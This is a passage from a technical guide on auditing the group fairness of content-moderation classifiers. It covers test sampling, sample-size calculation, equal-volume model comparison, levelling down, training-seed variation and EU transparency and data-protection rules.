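Swapping identity terms also works for posts but not for whole accounts. An engineer can replace "gay" with "straight" in a sentence, but can't change someone's nationality while keeping a believable history of friends, languages and posting times. Age is easier to label than hate speech because it has a correct answer, which documents can often confirm. But people who agree to show documents may differ from those who refuse, so a system trained only on verified users could still be least accurate for people without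 ID.

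## Checking whether decisions became fairer

If people without ID are missing from the training data, they are probably missing from the test data too, and an audit can't find errors on people it leaves out. The result also depends on the threshold, the number of posts and the measure. A team that makes these choices after seeing the numbers can usually find a combination that shows an improvement. It is safer to work in this order:

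1. Choose the groups, the measures and the size of change that would matter.
2. Draw a test set from live posts, and have people label it without seeing either model's scores.
3. Run the old and new models on the same posts under the platform's threshold rule, and report FPR and FNR for every group, with intervals.
4. Compare the models again with both flagging the same number of posts.
5. Convert the changes into posts and people.
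6. Retrain both versions several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Fixing the groups and measures

Suppose a team checks FPR and FNR for each of the eight identities in CivilComments, which makes 16 comparisons. If rebalancing had changed nothing and each comparison independently had a 5 percent chance of showing a "significant" change, the team would still have about a 56 percent chance of finding at least one.

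The team should write down one or two main comparisons beforehand, which prevents it from later picking one that looks good by chance. These might be the FPR for harmless posts that mention Muslims and the FNR for posts that attack Muslims. The team should still publish the other results, but treat them as tentative until it has checked them on new data. It should also decide in advance what would count as failure, such as a rise of more than three percentage points in any group's FNR.

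### A test set that matches live posts

A random sample of live posts keeps the real share of violations, so precision and the number of flags can be measured without correction. But if 1 percent of posts break the rules, 10,000 random posts contain only about 100 violations across all groups.

Labelling more of the high-scoring posts helps, as long as the team weights the results to match the real mix of posts. Suppose a system flags 20,000 of a million posts. Annotators label 1,000 of the flagged posts and find 300 violations, then label 2,000 of the unflagged posts and find four. Each labelled post represents 20 posts if it was flagged and 490 if it wasn't. The system therefore caught an estimated 6,000 violations and missed 1,960, a false negative rate of about 25 percent.

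The estimate of missed violations is based on only four posts, so by chance alone the true false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 46 percent. Annotators can narrow that range by labeling extra posts that scored just below the threshold, where many of the missed violations probably are. The team should choose these posts using both models' scores, because a sample chosen using only the old model's scores will contain few of the violations that only the new model catches.

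### How many posts each group needs

To tell two groups' false positive rates apart, an auditor needs roughly this many harmless posts in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For rates of 5 and 7 percent,

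n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The table shows the 95 percent intervals that different sample sizes would give.

| Harmless posts in the group | Interval if the measured FPR is 5% | Interval if it is 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 3.4% to 13.7% |
| 500 | 3.4% to 7.3% | 5.1% to 9.6% |
| 2,200 | 4.2% to 6.0% | 6.0% to 8.1% |

With 100 posts in each group, the auditor would detect this difference only about one time in eleven. Small test sets therefore favour the platform, because nearly any system tested on them will show no significant difference between groups. An auditor who finds no significant difference should publish the confidence interval, so that readers can see how large the gap could still be.

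Measuring missed violations requires a much larger sample. Telling a false negative rate of 20 percent from one of 25 percent takes about 1,100 violating posts per group. If 1 percent of each group's posts are violations, a purely random sample would need about 110,000 posts from each group.

Comparing two models on one group takes fewer posts, because both models score the same ones. Suppose the old model flags 140 of 2,000 harmless posts and the new one flags 100. If both flag the same 70 posts, the old model alone flags another 70 and the new model alone flags another 30. The FPR has fallen by 2 percentage points, with an interval of 1.0 to 3.0. Treating the results as two separate samples would give a wider interval, 0.5 to 3.5. These calculations assume the posts are independent. If a few people wrote most of them, the auditor should calculate the intervals by resampling authors instead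 of posts.

### The same threshold, then the same number of flags

Comparing the old and new models under the platform's own rule, such as "flag everything above 0.5", shows what users would experience if the new model replaced the old one. It can't show whether the training data or a lower effective threshold caused the change. To separate the two, the auditor adjusts the new model's threshold until it flags as many posts as the old one.

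The earlier bell-curve example shows why both comparisons are needed. In each pair of figures, the first is for posts that mention an identity and the second is for posts that don't.

| | No balancing | Class balancing | Cell balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 posts at a threshold of 0.5 | 76 | 232 | 236 |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 3.5% / 1.3% | 21.7% / 11.6% | 15.9% / 15.9% |
| FPR at 76 flags per 1,000 | 3.5% / 1.3% | 3.5% / 1.3% | 2.2% / 2.2% |
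| FNR at 76 flags per 1,000 | 42.6% / 59.0% | 42.6% / 59.0% | 50.3% / 50.3% |

When both models flag the same number of posts, the class-balanced model makes exactly the same decisions as the unbalanced one, although the two seem very different at a threshold of 0.5. With the number of flags still equal, the cell-balanced model wrongly flags fewer harmless posts that mention an identity than the unbalanced model does, but it misses more of the violating ones.

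Real models won't match this closely, because retraining also changes how they rank posts. Comparing models at equal volume is also more realistic for a platform whose reviewers can only handle a fixed number of flags.

### From rates to posts and people

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 50,000 of which mention a particular group.

| | Posts that mention the group | Other posts |
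|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Share violating | 2% | 1% |
| FPR, before and after | 7% → 5% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| Change in wrongful flags per day | −980 | +1,881 |
| FNR, before and after | 20% → 26% | 20% → 19% |
| Change in missed violations per day | +60 | −95 |

The FPR gap has narrowed from 6 points to 3.8, but the platform now wrongly flags 901 more posts a day. A team could reasonably accept that increase, since harmless posts that mention the group are still four times as likely to be flagged as other harmless posts. It would be harder to defend leaving up 60 more attacks or other violations among posts about the group.

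The number of authors affected also matters. The 980 posts that are no longer wrongly flagged might come from 980 people, or from 50 people whose posts the old model repeatedly misclassified because of their dialect. The change would prevent more suspensions in the second case.

### When a gap closes because one group does worse

Suppose a system wrongly flags 6 percent of harmless posts in one group and 2 percent in another. If a new model brings both rates to 4 percent, the first group gains and the second loses. If it brings both to 6 percent, the second group is worse off and the first is no better off, which fairness researchers call levelling down. The gap score is zero in both cases, so an audit should also report how much of the narrowing came from each group. In the medical simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, for example, most of the narrowing came from extra misses in the minority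 group.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of loss happens. They tested eight methods for reducing bias, including Kamiran-Calders reweighting, on tables of data about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. Combining the data with four kinds of model gave 44 tasks, and they ran each method 20 times on every task. In 32 of the tasks, they compared a "privileged" group, which had been getting favourable predictions more often, with one other group.

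Across the 256 combinations of eight methods and 32 tasks, the privileged group's share of favourable predictions fell significantly in 133 combinations (52.0 percent) and rose in 19. Among privileged people who merited a favourable prediction, the share who got one fell in 130 combinations (50.8 percent). Depending on the method, the fall in favourable predictions was large in 31 to 63 percent of tasks.

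The other group's share of favourable predictions usually increased, rising in 164 combinations and falling in only eight. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the methods as zero-sum rather than levelling down. With reweighting, the average gain for one group almost equalled the average loss for the other.

| Share who got a favourable prediction | Before | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged group, everyone | 48.9% | 44.6% |
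| Other group, everyone | 34.8% | 38.5% |
| Privileged group, people who merited it | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Other group, people who merited it | 60.5% | 66.1% |

In the last two rows, a 9.9-point gap became a 1.5-point gap in the other direction, and about half of that change came from the privileged group's loss.

Results for moderation may be worse than this. Earlier studies of image and language classifiers did find levelling down, and Chen and colleagues think this may be because large models fit their training data almost perfectly and then do badly on new examples. Their own models fit less closely, misclassifying 9 percent of the training data on average. A fine-tuned language model is more like the models in the earlier studies, so a moderation team can't assume that a loss for one group will bring a gain for another.

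### Whether the losses can be justified

Critics of gap measures call them "strictly egalitarian", because a smaller gap counts as fairer even when closing it makes people worse off. Someone whose harmless post is removed has a complaint regardless of what happens to other people's posts, and the platform cannot justify the removal if nobody benefits.

Only part of the loss can be defended as the end of an unfair advantage. Mitigation reduced the share of favourable predictions among privileged people who didn't merit them in 117 of the 256 combinations, but it did the same to those who merited them in about as many. In the bell-curve example, harmless posts that mention no identity have such an advantage. Their FPR is only 1.3 percent because the model treats the absence of an identity word as a sign of innocence.

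Chen and colleagues are more concerned with whether people will accept mitigation. They cite research suggesting that even strong egalitarians may resist a policy if they believe one group's gain is another's loss. They propose correcting predictions only for the disadvantaged group. They tried this with MirrorFair, which combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy.

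In 19 of 32 tasks, the one-sided version of MirrorFair gave the privileged group more favourable predictions than the version applied to everyone. It gave fewer in one task. Accuracy was statistically tied in 28 tasks. But the gap between the groups' shares of favourable predictions was wider in 16 tasks and narrower in only one. Chen and colleagues see this as a flaw in the gap measures, which don't reflect the benefit of helping one group without hurting another.

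The remedy doesn't transfer easily to moderation. Across the eight methods, the disadvantaged group got more *unmerited* favourable predictions in 156 of the 256 combinations. Chen and colleagues count these as benefits to the group, but on a platform they would be missed violations, and the target of a violating post that stays up may belong to the group the platform wanted to help.

Pure levelling down, which makes some groups worse off and helps none, is very hard to defend. A transfer, which helps one group but harms another, can be reasonable if the group that gains was suffering the greater harm and the platform is open about who is made worse off. Before accepting either, a team should look for changes that make nobody worse off, such as better labels or new examples.

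### Chance differences between training runs

A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Changing the seed can change a model's fairness while its accuracy stays much the same. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 language models to detect toxic text in two datasets. They measured fairness as the larger of the gaps in FPR and FNR between texts that mention religion, race or gender and texts that don't. This gap could vary more between seeds than accuracy did, and model size explained little of the variation.

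Baldini and colleagues also found that fairness sometimes kept improving with more training data after accuracy had stopped improving. Teams that balance their data by removing examples may therefore see accuracy hold steady while the gap between groups grows.

Suppose a team trains each version of its classifier five times and gets these FPR gaps, in percentage points:

| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
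|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Rebalanced | 3.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

If the team had trained each version only once, it might have reported that rebalancing widened the gap by half (run 1) or nearly halved it (run 2). Over five runs, the average improvement is 0.4 points, with an interval from a 1.5-point improvement to a 0.7-point worsening. More test posts wouldn't show whether rebalancing narrows the gap, because the uncertainty comes from variation between training runs. A team that only wants to approve one finished model can skip the extra runs, but then it can't attribute the result to rebalancing and has to repeat the audit after every retraining.

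Individual decisions are even less stable. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a published model. For 34.2 percent of the texts, at least two of these versions disagreed about whether the text was toxic. Such disagreement between similarly accurate models is called predictive multiplicity.

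The 34 percent figure grows with the number of models, so it overstates the effect of a platform retraining once. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.4 percent of texts. The datasets were also designed to be difficult, and most live posts are easier. But the models sometimes disagreed even on texts where all the human annotators had agreed.

The disagreement also varied by targeted group. In the main experiment, it affected about 35 percent of texts targeting LGBTQ people and about 30 percent of those targeting women or men. With a second classifier, racist texts got conflicting decisions more than twice as often as sexist ones. Gomez and colleagues compare this to judges tossing coins, and argue that it violates procedural fairness even when the final decision is correct. The defense that any system has borderline cases which some arbitrary detail will decide is weaker when one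 group's posts are borderline more often than another's.

An auditor can measure how many decisions change from retraining alone by retraining the model on the original data with a new random seed. If that changes 8 percent of decisions and rebalancing changes 9 percent, rebalancing probably didn't cause most of the changes. The platform can also send human reviewers the posts on which the retrained versions disagree.

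### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish data on their moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million users in the EU, must do so twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The Commission says the reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Services have had to collect the data in a common format since July 2025, using templates from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The first reports in that format were due in late February 2026.

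Very large platforms break their accuracy figures down by language, so readers can check whether a system misses more abuse in Estonian than in German. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require error rates for religious, ethnic or other groups of people, so a platform can comply without finding out whether it removes harmless posts from some groups more often than others.

The published data also has serious faults. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the new reports from eight large platforms and 630 million records of individual moderation decisions. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports gave information that differed from their records. The records describe each decision but don't identify the post, so outsiders can't relabel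 a sample to check the error rates.

Auditing by group often requires data about religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, which EU law protects strictly. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of "high-risk" systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, added Article 4a, which extends this permission to providers and users of other AI systems.

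This matters because ordinary moderation classifiers don't appear to be high-risk. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists high-risk areas including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, but not content moderation. Age estimation from faces might count under biometrics. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems in these areas don't apply until December 2, 2027.

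Article 4a therefore seems to reach moderation systems, but it only gives permission. It states that it creates no obligation to look for bias outside high-risk systems. A platform that relies on it has to meet several conditions:

- The bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.
- Using the data must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
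- The platform has to secure the data, limit who can use it, and record why it was needed.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The platform has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

A team should therefore try word-based groups and matched test sentences first and, if these aren't enough, document why. The ban on access by other parties may prevent a platform from sharing the data with an outside auditor, though the platform could still publish error rates for each group. The deletion rule suits a one-off audit or rebalancing better than permanent thresholds based on each author's ethnicity or religion.

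The European Union uses the DSA's risk assessments and audits as the starting point for checking whether AI built into very large platforms complies with the AI Act. Those assessments must consider risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, so they are the most natural place for a platform to report gaps in FPR and FNR between groups.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | What to check next |
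|---|---|---|
| FPR rises and FNR falls in every group | Class balancing has lowered the effective threshold | Compare at the same number of flags |
| The FPR gap closes, but one group's FNR rises | The model no longer uses a real difference in base rates, or that group's violations are harder to detect | Missed violations among posts that target the group |
| BPSN AUC improves, but wrongful flags don't fall | The threshold no longer suits the new scores | Choose a new threshold on validation data |
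| The gap closes for "any identity" but not for one religion | The groups are too broad | Error rates for each identity, and for important combinations |
| Test results look fair, but one group keeps winning appeals | Annotators mislabelled that group's posts in a consistent way | Relabel a sample with more context |
| Results are good on test data but poor on posts collected another way | The model relies on a topic or source that happens to predict the label | Test on posts from a different source |
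| A few harmless posts now score close to 1 | The model has memorised heavily weighted examples | Stop training earlier or use less extreme weights |
| Precision is far lower in use than in the test | The test set contains too many violations | Recalculate precision at the live base rate |
| The gap changes a lot with each retraining | Seed variation | Average several runs of both versions |
| No group differs significantly from any other | Equal treatment, or too few posts to detect a gap | The width of each interval |
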